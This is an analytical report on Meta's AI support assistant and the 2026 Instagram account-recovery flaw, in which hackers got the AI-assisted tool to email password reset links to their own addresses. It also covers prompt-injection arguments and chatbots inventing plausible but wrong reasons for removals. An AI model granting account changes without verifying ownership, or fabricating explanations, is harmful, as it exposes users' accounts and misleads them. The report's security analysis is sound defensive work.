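Even so, it's unclear exactly what the assistant can change. The March announcement gave notification settings as an example of something people could ask about, while the product page lists updating them as a task the assistant can do. Meta also hasn't said which parts of a profile it can edit.

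The riskiest task in this group is changing contact details, which the product page lists alongside notification preferences. Users with a new phone number need an easy way to update it, but a hacker who has just got into an account also wants to change the contact details.

### Example: hiding posts from strangers

A teacher discovers that her pupils can read her Facebook posts, and wants only her friends to see them. She may need to change both her default audience, which applies to future posts, and the separate audience setting on each old post.

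To change the default by hand, she could follow a guide from the City of Billings, Montana, through "Settings & Privacy", "Settings", "Privacy" and "Your Activity" to a question about who can see her future posts. For an old post, she taps the three dots and selects "Edit audience". Dave's Computer Tips describes different screens, where she picks "Public", "Friends" or "Custom" as her default audience and presses "Next". An archived Facebook help article from 2021 covers the audience selector, a button below her name that sets who can see a post as she writes it. She can get lost if she follows instructions for an older version of the menus.

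With the assistant, the process probably looks like this:

1. She opens "Help & Settings" on Facebook and starts a chat with the assistant.
2. She writes that strangers can see her posts and that she wants only friends to see them.
3. The assistant asks whether she means future posts, old posts or both. (Inferred.)
4. It displays a message about updating the visibility of her posts. Meta's screenshot for the settings tasks shows such a message.
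5. She selects "Friends" and confirms the change. (Inferred.)
6. The assistant changes the setting. Meta lists managing privacy settings among its actions on Facebook, but doesn't show this final step.
7. She starts a new post and checks that the audience selector shows "Friends". (A sensible precaution rather than something Meta describes.)

Most of what could go wrong is in step 3. If the assistant changes only the default for new posts, it can correctly report that it has updated her privacy settings even though her pupils can still read ten years of old posts. A Help Center article might cause the same misunderstanding, but the assistant can see some of her account and could in principle warn her that the old posts are still public. It's unclear whether it does this, or whether it can change the privacy of many old posts at once.

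### Example: asking why a post was removed

A man jokes on Facebook that he'll kill his brother for losing their football bet, and Facebook removes the post as a threat. The steps that don't involve the assistant come from Meta's 2022 description of appeals.

1. Facebook notifies him of the removal and lets him accept the decision or ask for another review.
2. He opens the assistant instead and asks why the post has gone.
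3. The assistant looks up the decision. (Inferred from Meta's promise to tailor help to his account and recent activity.)
4. It explains the removal and offers him a way to request a review. Meta's screenshot for this group of tasks shows both.
5. He requests the review. Either the assistant files the appeal or it opens Facebook's usual appeal screen. (Inferred, because Meta doesn't show what happens after he selects the option.)
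6. Meta reviews the post again and keeps it hidden in the meantime. If the reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down. If not, it goes to another reviewer, who makes the final decision.
7. He asks the assistant what has happened to his appeal, and it tells him the status. (Meta lists tracking as a task, but what the user sees is inferred.)

The assistant helps him ask for a decision and then tells him the result. Reviewers decide the outcome in step 6, and Meta's description doesn't mention the assistant having any role in that decision. One reviewer is enough to keep his joke off Facebook, but two have to disagree with the removal before it is restored.

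He may not get a decision. Meta said in the same description that it uses both people and technology to process appeals, and that it may not be able to review everything in busy periods. It also offers no appeal for some of the most serious violations, such as images of child exploitation.

The explanation in step 4 could also vary a lot in quality. The assistant might just name the rule against threats, which the man could probably guess. To write a good appeal, he would want to know why Facebook took an obvious joke seriously. The assistant would need the reasons behind the original decision to tell him that, if anyone recorded them. Chatbots can easily produce a plausible reason from the wording of the post and the rule. If that reason is wrong, he'll spend his appeal arguing against a point nobody at Meta made. Meta hasn't said what information the assistant uses to write its explanations.

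If Meta upholds the removal, he may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, a separate body that reviews some of Meta's content decisions. According to Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board*, eligible users get a reference ID in their Support Inbox, and the board chooses which cases to hear. Some users may also be able to go to Appeals Centre Europe if the platform made its decision within the past six months. For the latter, he would need a reference from his notifications, Profile Status or Account Status. Meta says the assistant helps people learn about appeal options but doesn't say whether it tells them about either body.

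### The assistant compared with an article, a form and a person

| | Help Center article | Report form | Assistant | Human agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | None, apart from finding and reading it | None to send it, but an uncertain wait for a decision | Typically under five seconds for a reply, according to Meta | No general figure from Meta |
| Knowledge of the user's account | None | Mostly what the user enters | Account, device and recent activity | Depends on which records the agent can open |
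| Power to act | None | Submits a report | Some changes and reports on Facebook | Depends on the agent's job |
| Power to reverse a decision | None | None, but can start a review | None that Meta has announced, but can help request a review | Some, for staff who handle appeals |
| Route to a person | None directly | A person may review the report but not reply | None that Meta has announced | Already a person |

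The assistant has a fairly clear advantage over a help article, since it can potentially both pick out the relevant advice and make the change. Meta seems to see it as the next step for readers who are still stuck. The help article *Delete your Messenger profile without a Facebook profile* ends with a link to the assistant and the promise "Resolve issues, make changes and get support in real time". Readers of the article have to select their device, because the feature it describes doesn't work on computers. The assistant should already have that information.

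Compared with a report form, the assistant mainly helps people know what to send and find out what happened to their report. The review itself may be the same, so people who complain about slow or mistaken decisions gain much less than people who couldn't find the form.

A human agent is better than the assistant mainly when the problem doesn't fit a standard category or when someone has to weigh conflicting evidence. But an agent without the authority to change a decision may not be able to help either. Live support told some Meta Verified subscribers only that the decision was final, which the assistant could have told them in seconds.

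Meta still hasn't described any way for the assistant to pass a difficult case to an employee, which is a serious gap. On its phone support page, Meta says it has no general public number for customer service and directs people without a Meta Verified subscription to the Help Centers. People in the EU can also use a contact form, which produces an automated email and sometimes a reporting number.

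Meta disabled the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, in September 2026. She said she could reach only AI chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*). *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the chatbots couldn't resolve the problem and that Meta closed her appeal within minutes. It isn't clear whether the support assistant was one of those chatbots. When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta pointed to its blog post about support, including the March update that announced the assistant.

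### The model and the user's data

Meta hasn't named the model that runs the assistant in its announcements or on the product page. The name "Meta AI support assistant" suggests a connection with the general Meta AI chatbot, but the two could use different models, or the same model with different instructions and access to different account tools. Outsiders also can't tell when Meta replaces the model, so a user who got a bad answer in March can't know whether the same system was still answering questions in November.

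Meta also hasn't explained how the assistant uses data about a user's account, device and recent activity. It could use the device type to choose between iPhone and Android instructions. Recent activity could help it identify which removed post a user is asking about, or detect that a request for a new password came shortly after a login from an unfamiliar place. These are guesses, and Meta hasn't published a list of the records the assistant can read or change.

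Support chats can include sensitive details, such as accounts of harassment or fraud, or a user's reasons for hiding posts from an ex-partner. The best evidence of what Meta does with these chats comes from a Facebook help page. On 27 May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Meta AI Labeling Policy* (2026), which tracks changes to the page, recorded a new notice that interactions with AIs would help improve AI at Meta. The page had previously referred users to Meta's general terms, AI terms and privacy policy, but now mentioned only the AI terms.

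On 3 June ConductAtlas again recorded the notice as new, this time alongside a description of the support assistant. ConductAtlas reported that both had gone by 26 June and classed the change as a loss of transparency. But the tracking software may have been loading versions of the page meant for different countries, since the spelling changed from "Help Center" to "Help Centre" in the May record and back again in the June record. Either way, the notice's disappearance doesn't show that Meta stopped using the chats.

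Meta's general policies give it broad permission to use people's interactions with its AI. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) explains that its generative AI features may keep what a person writes in order to personalise replies, and that Meta may share some questions with partners such as search providers. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's privacy policy allows the company to use these interactions to develop its AI and to personalise ads.

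Fortune (2025) reported that Meta keeps AI chats according to its broader privacy policy, and that users can "reset or correct an AI" through their settings. None of these sources deals specifically with support chats. Meta hasn't published how long it keeps them, whether a reset deletes them, or whether it excludes them from the data it uses to choose ads.

### Confirmation before an action

Meta says the assistant will act "if you'd like", which suggests that it asks first. The reporting screenshot shows a form, and the screenshot about removed content shows a review option, which also suggests that users have to press something before the assistant submits anything. But Meta hasn't published a rule requiring this, or said whether users can undo an action from the chat.

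Confirmation protects the teacher from a misunderstanding about which posts she wants to hide, but not from someone who has picked up her unlocked phone, because that person can press "confirm" too. For a change to her email address or password, Meta would also need to check who is asking, perhaps by requiring the current password or a code sent to the old address. Meta's descriptions of the assistant don't mention such a check. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that hackers took over Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026 by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses.

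## April to June 2026: the recovery flaw that exposed Instagram accounts

Meta explained those takeovers on 5 June 2026 in letters to state attorneys general. It said hackers had exploited High Touch Support (HTS), an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), addressed to Nebraska's attorney general, describes how the tool sent password reset links to email addresses that didn't belong to the accounts' owners. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the total number of people affected at 20,225.

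The letter doesn't mention the Meta AI support assistant. Reporters treated HTS and the assistant as one product, and a screenshot in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) shows the assistant's chat window during a request for help with a hacked account. HTS could be Meta's internal name for the help the assistant gave locked-out Instagram users, or a separate recovery system that the assistant passed requests to.

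### The check that failed

A locked-out user could ask HTS to email a reset link. Instagram's software should have checked whether the address the user gave matched the one on the account before sending the link. The table follows Meta's description, though the exact order of the steps is inferred.

| Step | How it should have worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A locked-out person names an account and gives an email address | The same |
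| Check | Software compares the address with the account's records | The software didn't make this comparison properly |
| Unknown address | The software rejects the request | The software sent a reset link there anyway |
| New password | Only someone who can open the owner's inbox can set one | Whoever had made the request could set one |
| Login | An account with 2FA still requires a second proof | The same, according to Meta |

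To abuse an ordinary password reset, a hacker needs access to the owner's inbox, but with HTS they could use any inbox. People could therefore lose their accounts through this flaw even if they had never fallen for a scam or reused a password.

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that the tool also seemed to consider where a request came from, but the hackers got past that check too. The article noted that in December Meta had promoted its recognition of familiar locations.

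Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the chatbot would add a new email address to an existing account, but Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that wasn't on the account. The difference matters because, if the hacker's address is still on the account after the owner gets back in, the hacker can request another reset link and even a working check would approve it. Meta didn't say in its list of remedies whether it removed addresses that hackers had added.

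It's also unclear whom the corrected check would help. Meta refers in one sentence to the address "associated with" the account, and in the next to addresses "not previously associated" with it. If only the current address counts, the woman whose hacker replaced her email address is refused a link, and the hacker could get one. If former addresses also count, she can recover the account through her old inbox, but so can anyone who gets into an inbox she abandoned years ago.

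### From the first misuse to the filings

Meta told Maine that the breach began on 17 April 2026, about four weeks after it released the assistant. It discovered the breach on 31 May, 44 days later. If hackers entered all 20,225 accounts in those 44 days, they averaged about 460 a day, although the pace may well have increased as more of them learned the method.

Meta hasn't said how it found out about the flaw. By that weekend, hackers had put pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. On the Sunday, Krebs on Security reported, instructions for exploiting the flaw began to spread through several channels on the messaging app Telegram. The timing suggests that Meta learned of the flaw from the publicity rather than its own monitoring. The takeover-detection system that Meta had described in March may have stopped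 some of these attempts, but it can't have stopped enough to make Meta look for a common cause.

The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, came out on 1 June. The same day, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote on X that the company had resolved the issue and was securing affected accounts. Meta repeated this to Global News on 2 June. But that day more users reported losing their accounts, and hackers on Telegram said the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, which cited TechCrunch.

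Meta filed its notice in Maine late on Friday 5 June. The form gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, nearly three weeks after Meta discovered the breach. Before then, Instagram had sent many of them password reset messages and warnings of suspicious activity.

Several outlets reported a longer campaign than Meta's dates allow. Those dates, 17 April to 31 May, span six weeks and two days. The Decoder wrote that the campaign ran for nearly seven weeks, and also that hackers had used the chatbot "for months". The filing came seven weeks after the first misuse, so the writer may have counted to the filing date instead of 31 May.

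Hackers may have started exploiting the flaw before 17 April, however. Tangermann reported on 1 June that it had existed for several months, citing Telegram messages that 404 Media had seen. That would date it to March or earlier, possibly before Meta released the assistant on 19 March. But a flaw can exist for some time before anyone exploits it, and hackers who sell stolen accounts have reasons to exaggerate how long they've had a secret method. Meta may also have missed earlier misuse. Its date presumably comes from the earliest reset it identified as suspicious, and it hasn't explained how it searched. The 17 April date is better supported, but it's safer to treat it as the start of the misuse Meta found.

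### Whose accounts

The accounts that made the news belonged to well-known institutions and to people with short usernames. Reporters named the dormant Obama White House account and those of the Space Force's John Bentivegna and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* added Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, who said she had lost a five-letter username, and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee.

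Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but disputed that they had used this flaw. Android Central's *Meta AI was used to steal many high-profile Instagram accounts*, relaying a BBC report, says Stone also rejected the idea that Meta's AI had helped hackers take over world leaders' accounts. Much of the evidence to the contrary comes from the hackers, who posted images of the defaced accounts on the same Telegram channel as a video of the method. They may have been telling the truth, but claiming famous victims would also have been good publicity for them. The Obama White House account, the best-known example of the breach, may therefore not have been part of it.

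The hackers probably stood to make most of their money from usernames. Collectors pay for short names, first names and country names, which Instagram's earliest users claimed. Hackers said the usernames they had taken with this method could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total, according to Krebs on Security. The Next Web noted that thieves had previously needed to trick the owner, break into an email account or bribe someone at a phone company. These sales make the harm harder to undo, since a buyer may have renamed or resold the account by the time the original owner complains.

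### How many people, and where

The figure of 20,225 in the Maine filing is probably an upper bound on how many people lost control of their accounts, although This week in security and The Decoder both wrote that "at least" that many had. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta explains that it counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they didn't have 2FA turned on, and an unauthorised person had probably got into the account. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the real owners. That explanation strictly covers only Nebraska's users, but SecurityWeek applied the same reasoning to the national filing, and it would be odd for Meta to count the two differently.

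The figure is an upper bound only on what Meta chose to count. It excludes users with 2FA whose passwords a hacker changed, although their old passwords would have stopped working. It also excludes anyone who had exchanged private messages with a victim, although the hacker could read those messages. If Meta's records missed some resets, the number of takeovers could be higher than the figure.

Meta didn't say whether the total covers the whole world or only the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats it as a U.S. total, without giving a reason beyond the filings. Maine's form just requires the total number of people affected, including residents of the state. Two states' figures are public, which allows a rough test. If all the victims were American and hackers chose them more or less at random, each state's share of the victims should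 be close to its share of the U.S. population of about 342 million.

| | Population | Users Meta counted | Users expected if all 20,225 were in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | About 1.4 million | 30 | About 83 |
| Nebraska | About 2.0 million | 37 | About 118 |

Both states had roughly a third of the expected number. At their combined rate, the whole country would have about 6,700 victims, leaving some 13,500 elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that 20,225 is a worldwide total, but this is an inference from 67 people in two fairly small states.

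Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large in both states. The stronger objection is that hackers didn't choose at random. They wanted rare usernames and famous accounts, and there are presumably more of those in California and New York than in Nebraska. But if the total were entirely American, people in the rest of the country would have been about three times as likely to lose an account as people in Maine and Nebraska. That's possible if hackers mainly went after valuable accounts. It seems less likely if the count includes thousands of ordinary users, and 20,000 is a lot of accounts for hackers who were after rare names.

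A worldwide total is hard to reconcile with Meta's March announcement, which limited the assistant's help for locked-out users to the US and Canada. Applying the same rate to Canada adds only about 800 people. Either HTS was available in many more countries than the announcement implied, it was a different service from the one Meta announced, or the two states are not representative of the rest.

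### Did 2FA protect people?

Meta says the hacker could log in after resetting the password only if the owner hadn't turned on 2FA. The hackers who released the video also said their method failed against every account that had it. Their statement is fairly good evidence that 2FA worked, because people promoting a method for stealing accounts don't usually understate what it can do. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind of 2FA Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

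Some outlets reported the opposite. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* states that the hackers bypassed 2FA entirely, and Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let them complete 2FA. These outlets may have confused two kinds of code. The recovery process sent a one-time code to the email address the hacker had supplied, to confirm that he had access to that inbox. This resembles 2FA but is separate from the check at login, so a hacker could enter the recovery code correctly and still be stopped by 2FA.

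Wong's case is harder to reconcile with Meta's version. She said that someone had taken a secondary account of hers with a four-letter username even though it had 2FA, and that someone had again changed the password on her main account. The password change is consistent with Meta's version, since HTS could reset the password of an account with 2FA and leave the hacker stuck at the next screen. The loss of the secondary account contradicts that version if the hacker used HTS, but he may have used another method, as thieves had been after such usernames for years. Wong knows much more about how Instagram works than most users, so her claim deserves some weight, but Meta hasn't publicly explained what happened to the secondary account.

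The dispute also affects the count, because Meta left out everyone with 2FA on the grounds that hackers couldn't have got into their accounts. If Meta is wrong, its figures omit any users with 2FA whose accounts were hacked.

Two-factor authentication (2FA) seems to have stopped most attempts to use this flaw. Android Authority, however, told readers that even with 2FA there was no real way to protect an account until Meta fixed the flaw. On the evidence available, that was bad advice, because anyone who decided 2FA was pointless would have been in more danger.

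### Was the flaw still open on 2 June?

Wong and Crawford both reported takeovers after Meta had announced the fix, and many commenters said the same had happened to them. Users of one Telegram channel claimed that Meta had made the tool harder to reach without fixing the underlying fault. But Meta said in its letter that on the day it discovered the misuse, it turned off the tool, took the faulty code out of service and cancelled all the links that code had produced.

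Some of the reports on 2 June could be late effects of earlier takeovers. A person who rarely opens Instagram might not learn until Tuesday that a hacker had got in the previous Thursday. Meta's efforts to secure accounts were also causing alarm. Stone said that some users might get password reset notifications and that others would have to answer security questions at login. An unrequested reset message would look like an attack to an owner who had just read about the hack. Neither explanation accounts for Wong's report that someone had changed her password after the announcement, and nobody outside Meta has published a test showing when the flaw was closed.

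Stone said on 1 June that the problem "has already been fixed", but Meta had only closed the hole by switching the service off. Four days later, Meta's lawyer wrote that the company would repair the check before it relaunched the tool. Switching the service off was the right emergency response, but it also took away one way for locked-out users to get help.

### Was the AI at fault?

In its letter, Meta says HTS "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its 'AI' Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) reads the same letter as a confession. Each is partly right, depending on whether the separate code counts as part of the tool.

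A sensible rule for systems like this is to let a chatbot take the request but have ordinary code decide whether the person has proved ownership. A language model's reply depends on how a message is worded, and a hacker can keep trying different wordings until one works. Code that compares two email addresses gives the same result regardless of the wording. If that check works, the system won't send the link, even if the hacker gets the chatbot to accept the request.

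By Meta's account, it had followed this rule but made a mistake in the code. The chatbot passed on a kind of request that real users make every day, and the software behind it failed to reject the false ones. The same bug behind a plain web form would have had the same result. This is a valid defence of the chatbot but a weak one of HTS, because a recovery service that emails a stranger the means to take over someone else's account isn't working properly, whichever component was supposed to check the address. Meta could have found the bug by requesting a link to an address that wasn't on the account.

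Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, blamed the way Meta had connected the chatbot to its systems. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, posted on 1 June, four days before Meta's explanation, Willison (2026) objected that the chatbot could skip through the whole recovery process. He advised companies not to set up support bots in a way that allows "one-shot account takeovers".

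Meta's later account weakens his description, since the chatbot apparently wasn't supposed to be able to skip the check, but his advice mostly still holds. One faulty comparison let strangers take over any account without 2FA, so nothing else in the process was strong enough to stop them. Meta could have sent a warning to the old address and waited a day before acting, or asked for a video selfie whenever someone gave an unfamiliar address. Either step would have annoyed some genuine owners but made a single bug much less damaging.

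Scammers have long talked human support staff into handing over accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, argued to Krebs on Security that chatbots are just as ready to help and just as easy to trick. He expects many more such attacks. Experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* called the case "prompt injection", in which an attacker writes text that gets a language model to depart from its instructions.

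That is a serious risk for chatbots in general, but there's little sign of it here. The published accounts describe a plain request, with no elaborate story or hidden instructions, and Willison thought it barely counted as prompt injection. If Meta's explanation is right, the hackers didn't need to persuade the chatbot of anything. Goldin's reading would have more support if the chatbot had refused some requests and then granted them when they were reworded, but nobody has published evidence of that. Nobody outside Meta has examined the code either, so the claim that the fault lay outside the chatbot comes only from Meta, which built both the chatbot and the part it blames.

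Two other experts who spoke to Reuters described the problem more accurately. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift said Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls", and Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said the concern was the safeguards around what an AI may do, not necessarily AI itself. Both descriptions are consistent with either a missing check or a broken one.

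A human agent might not have prevented the problem, although The Next Web argued that one would have verified who was asking. Meta had reportedly disciplined dozens of workers in 2022 over a private route for recovering accounts, and an agent using the same faulty software might have sent the same links. But a person might have become suspicious after the tenth request of the day for a rare username. A chatbot that treats every conversation separately would miss that pattern unless other software checked for it across conversations.

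The rule about ordinary code also has a drawback. A comparison of email addresses allows no judgement, so it will reject a recovery request from the woman whose hacker has replaced all her contact details. If Meta had a chatbot weigh her other evidence, Goldin's warning would apply.

Some critics also blamed Meta's layoffs. The company cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026 and moved another 7,000 people to AI projects, and Android Authority mentioned unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%. The May cuts can't have created the flaw, because hackers were already using it in April. The cuts might have delayed its discovery, but there's no public evidence that they did.

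### What Meta did about it

The Nebraska letter sets out what Meta had already done by 5 June:

- It turned off HTS and removed the faulty code from service.
- It cancelled every unused reset link that the code had produced.
- It put all potentially affected accounts behind a compulsory security check, so that nobody could use them without first proving who they were.
- It told affected users to reset their passwords and log in again through verified channels.

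Meta also promised to fix the email address comparison before relaunching HTS, to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms, and to send users a notice recommending 2FA. It gave no date for the relaunch.

The compulsory check was most useful to people who had already lost an account, because cancelling unused links does not stop a hacker who has already used one. How well the check worked depends on what proof Meta asked for, which Meta did not specify in its letter. A code sent to an email address that the hacker had added would let him back in, while a video selfie could keep him out. Wong told Reuters that it took about five to ten minutes to get her account back.

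Meta said it was "unaware" of what personal information the hackers had looked at, if any. It listed what they could have reached, which was nearly everything in an account: contact details, date of birth, posts, private messages, activity history and links to other services. Meta's statement doesn't rule out that the hackers looked at this information, and a victim would be wise to assume they did. *This week in security* asked Meta's press office to clarify and had received no reply by early Saturday. Meta didn't offer victims identity-theft protection, according to the Maine Attorney General's entry.

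### Regulators, lawsuits and investors

The filings in Maine and Nebraska are notices under state laws that require companies to report certain breaches. They aren't findings that Meta broke the law. ClaimDepot reports that Meta also notified California and Vermont. No attorney general appears to have announced an investigation or penalty over the flaw, although these offices often investigate for a long time before commenting publicly.

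If the total is worldwide, Meta may also have had reporting duties in Europe. EU law generally requires a company to report a personal data breach to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Meta's regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Such reports usually stay confidential, so we can't tell from the lack of a public report whether Meta made one.

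In June, ClassActionU, a website that recruits clients for group lawsuits, invited affected users to check whether they could join a possible case against Meta. No lawsuit over the flaw seems to have become public since. Isgur's lawsuit doesn't cover Instagram accounts.

Reuters reported on 3 June that the hack had sent Meta's shares down more than 5%, at a time when investors were already worried about the company's plan to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure. The hack probably explains little of that fall. Compensating 20,000 people would cost Meta very little, so the hack could have caused a large fall only if investors saw it as a sign of trouble with the company's wider AI plans.

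Meta has admitted in writing that its system sent reset links to the wrong people, which would give anyone who sued over the flaw an advantage Isgur didn't have. They would still need to show that this broke a promise or a legal duty, and that it harmed them. Someone who got an account back within minutes, as Wong did, might struggle to show much of a loss. The complaint would be stronger if a hacker had read the user's private messages, but the user might be unable to prove that, because Meta says it doesn't know what the hackers saw.

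## June to December 2026: what remained available and who could reach a person

Meta doesn't seem to have announced a relaunch of High Touch Support (HTS), the Instagram recovery tool it switched off on 31 May 2026. The loudest complaints of the following months came instead from people whose accounts Meta had disabled and who couldn't reach anyone at the company to discuss it.

### What the assistant offered after the breach

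The best public evidence is a copy of Meta's product page saved on 21 September. Meta still described the assistant's actions there as "coming soon to Instagram" and limited help for logged-out users to "select cases" in the US and Canada. Going by the page, the assistant had not gained actions on Instagram since March, and help for locked-out users had not expanded to more countries.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta may not have updated the page. Six months after the release, the page still described the assistant as "now rolling out" and didn't mention the breach. If HTS was the service that helped locked-out Instagram users, Meta was either still advertising it months after switching it off or had quietly brought it back. If HTS was a separate service, the help described on the page may never have stopped. A locked-out user in Ohio could have found out by trying it,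 but nobody seems to have published such a test.

Meanwhile, Meta was giving chatbots more of its support work. On 4 August, it made a separate product, the Meta AI Developer Assistant, the main way to get help for programmers who build on its platforms. In Meta's announcement, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support*, Lieberman (2026) wrote that developers now describe a problem in a chat instead of filing a ticket and waiting. Lieberman reported "considerable increases" in first-time app approvals among developers who had used an earlier version, but gave no figures and didn't mention whether developers could still file a ticket if the chatbot failed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option*, called the change a step towards fully automated support.

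### Jasmine Ault's accounts

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who could reach only chatbots, learned that Meta had permanently shut her Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, according to Karadeglija. The Facebook account was 20 years old. One Instagram account dated from 2011, and the other was for her dog.

Ault told CBC News that she had stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal, according to SmarterArticles. Meta closed her case within minutes and told her she couldn't appeal again. It said her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but never told her which rule she had broken. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, expecting to reach a person, but reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket and told her she had used up her support interactions.

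The chatbots could answer Ault and close her tickets, but they couldn't restore the accounts or get her appeal reopened. Meta has a good reason not to let a chatbot restore accounts by itself, since people banned for fraud would try to exploit it as hackers had exploited HTS. But that doesn't explain why nobody could tell her which rule she had broken.

Meta responded to The Canadian Press only by pointing to its post about support and the assistant. That was odd, because Ault's appeal had already failed and Meta has never announced that the assistant can overturn a decision. Ault lived in one of the two countries where logged-out users could get help in "select cases", but Meta hadn't said whether those included disabled accounts.

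Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her. She found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban, and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. This is consistent with a hacker breaking the rules from her account, but it doesn't show that one did.

Some coverage went further than the evidence. TechRadar wrote in the headline of *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* that the woman's appeals fell "on AI's deaf ears", but it's unclear whether software or a person rejected her appeal.

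Ault works in marketing and communications and had used her accounts to attract consulting clients, who could no longer see her work. She also worried that friends would think she had blocked them. Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at York University, told The Canadian Press that social media regulation should cover the ability to talk to a human at the company.

### The July reports of mistaken bans

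Others had already made complaints like Ault's. On 21 July, The New York Times described several people who had lost accounts and couldn't get their cases properly heard. In August, CP24's *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* (2026) reported that Laetitia Van Ruymbeke learned Meta had disabled her 16-year-old Instagram account when her sister texted to ask whether she had deleted it.

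One of them was Camille Hanson, whose case Constantin (2026) describes in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. She runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March, Meta flagged their Facebook and Instagram accounts, with nearly a million followers, for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed and a week later received a rejection that read in part, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that Meta never told the couple which post was the problem.

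Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

Rodney's case is hard for any appeal system that looks only at what an account posted. If the hackers posted the material, a reviewer could correctly decide that it broke the rules and still punish the wrong person. The reviewer would also need to know that someone had logged in from an unfamiliar place shortly before. Meta has such login data, and in March it described software that uses it to stop takeovers, but it hasn't said whether the people or systems handling appeals can see it.

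Meta restored some of the accounts after the Times asked about them. It restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, and then reinstated him. In Australia the year before, Madison Archer, a beautician, posted a video of herself with her daughter and then lost an Instagram account she had built over nine years. Meta refused her appeal, but it also apologised and restored her account after ABC News got in touch, according to SmarterArticles.

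These restorations show that someone at Meta can reverse a decision the company has told a user is final, and that a journalist's email could get a banned user's account restored after an appeal and identity documents had failed. They don't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong, because reporters look for people with convincing stories.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes than what?

Meta denied that AI was making its moderation worse. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had flagged.

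Meta has not published the error rate behind the 13% figure, which makes the figure less useful. Suppose human reviewers get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. Software with a 13% lower error rate would get 87 wrong. But software can also make far more decisions, and if it made 2,000 in the time reviewers made 1,000, it would get 174 wrong. It could therefore be more accurate than the staff it replaced and still wrongly ban more people. It is also unclear whether the figure covers bans or mostly decisions about single posts, where a mistake does the user much less harm.

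The point about older tools is a fair defence of the new ones, but it's no comfort to the people affected, since the older automated tools are still Meta's. It also doesn't explain who or what rejected their appeals.

Meta's other published error rates are hard to compare with each other. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two of every ten content removals may have been mistakes. Meta has since reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter. SmarterArticles quotes both figures. The second is much lower partly because it is a share of everything people post, while the first is a share of what Meta removes. If Meta removed 1% of all posts and one in ten of those removals was wrong, its wrongful removals would be 0.1% of all posts. Meta separately reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US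 by about half in early 2025, so its accuracy probably did improve somewhat. It also disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

Neither these figures nor the petitions show how many accounts Meta has wrongly disabled. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, but some of them may never have lost an account. In the same article, Constantin puts the number of Instagram accounts hit through the support chatbot at 34,000, without explaining why this differs from the 20,225 people in Meta's June filing.

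### The Oversight Board's first case about a ban

On 4 June 2026, the day before Meta reported the recovery flaw to the states, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanently disabled account. The account's owner had more than 70,000 Instagram followers and had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but objected to how Meta handles bans in general. The journalist got Meta to review the threats only by complaining to employees she knew.

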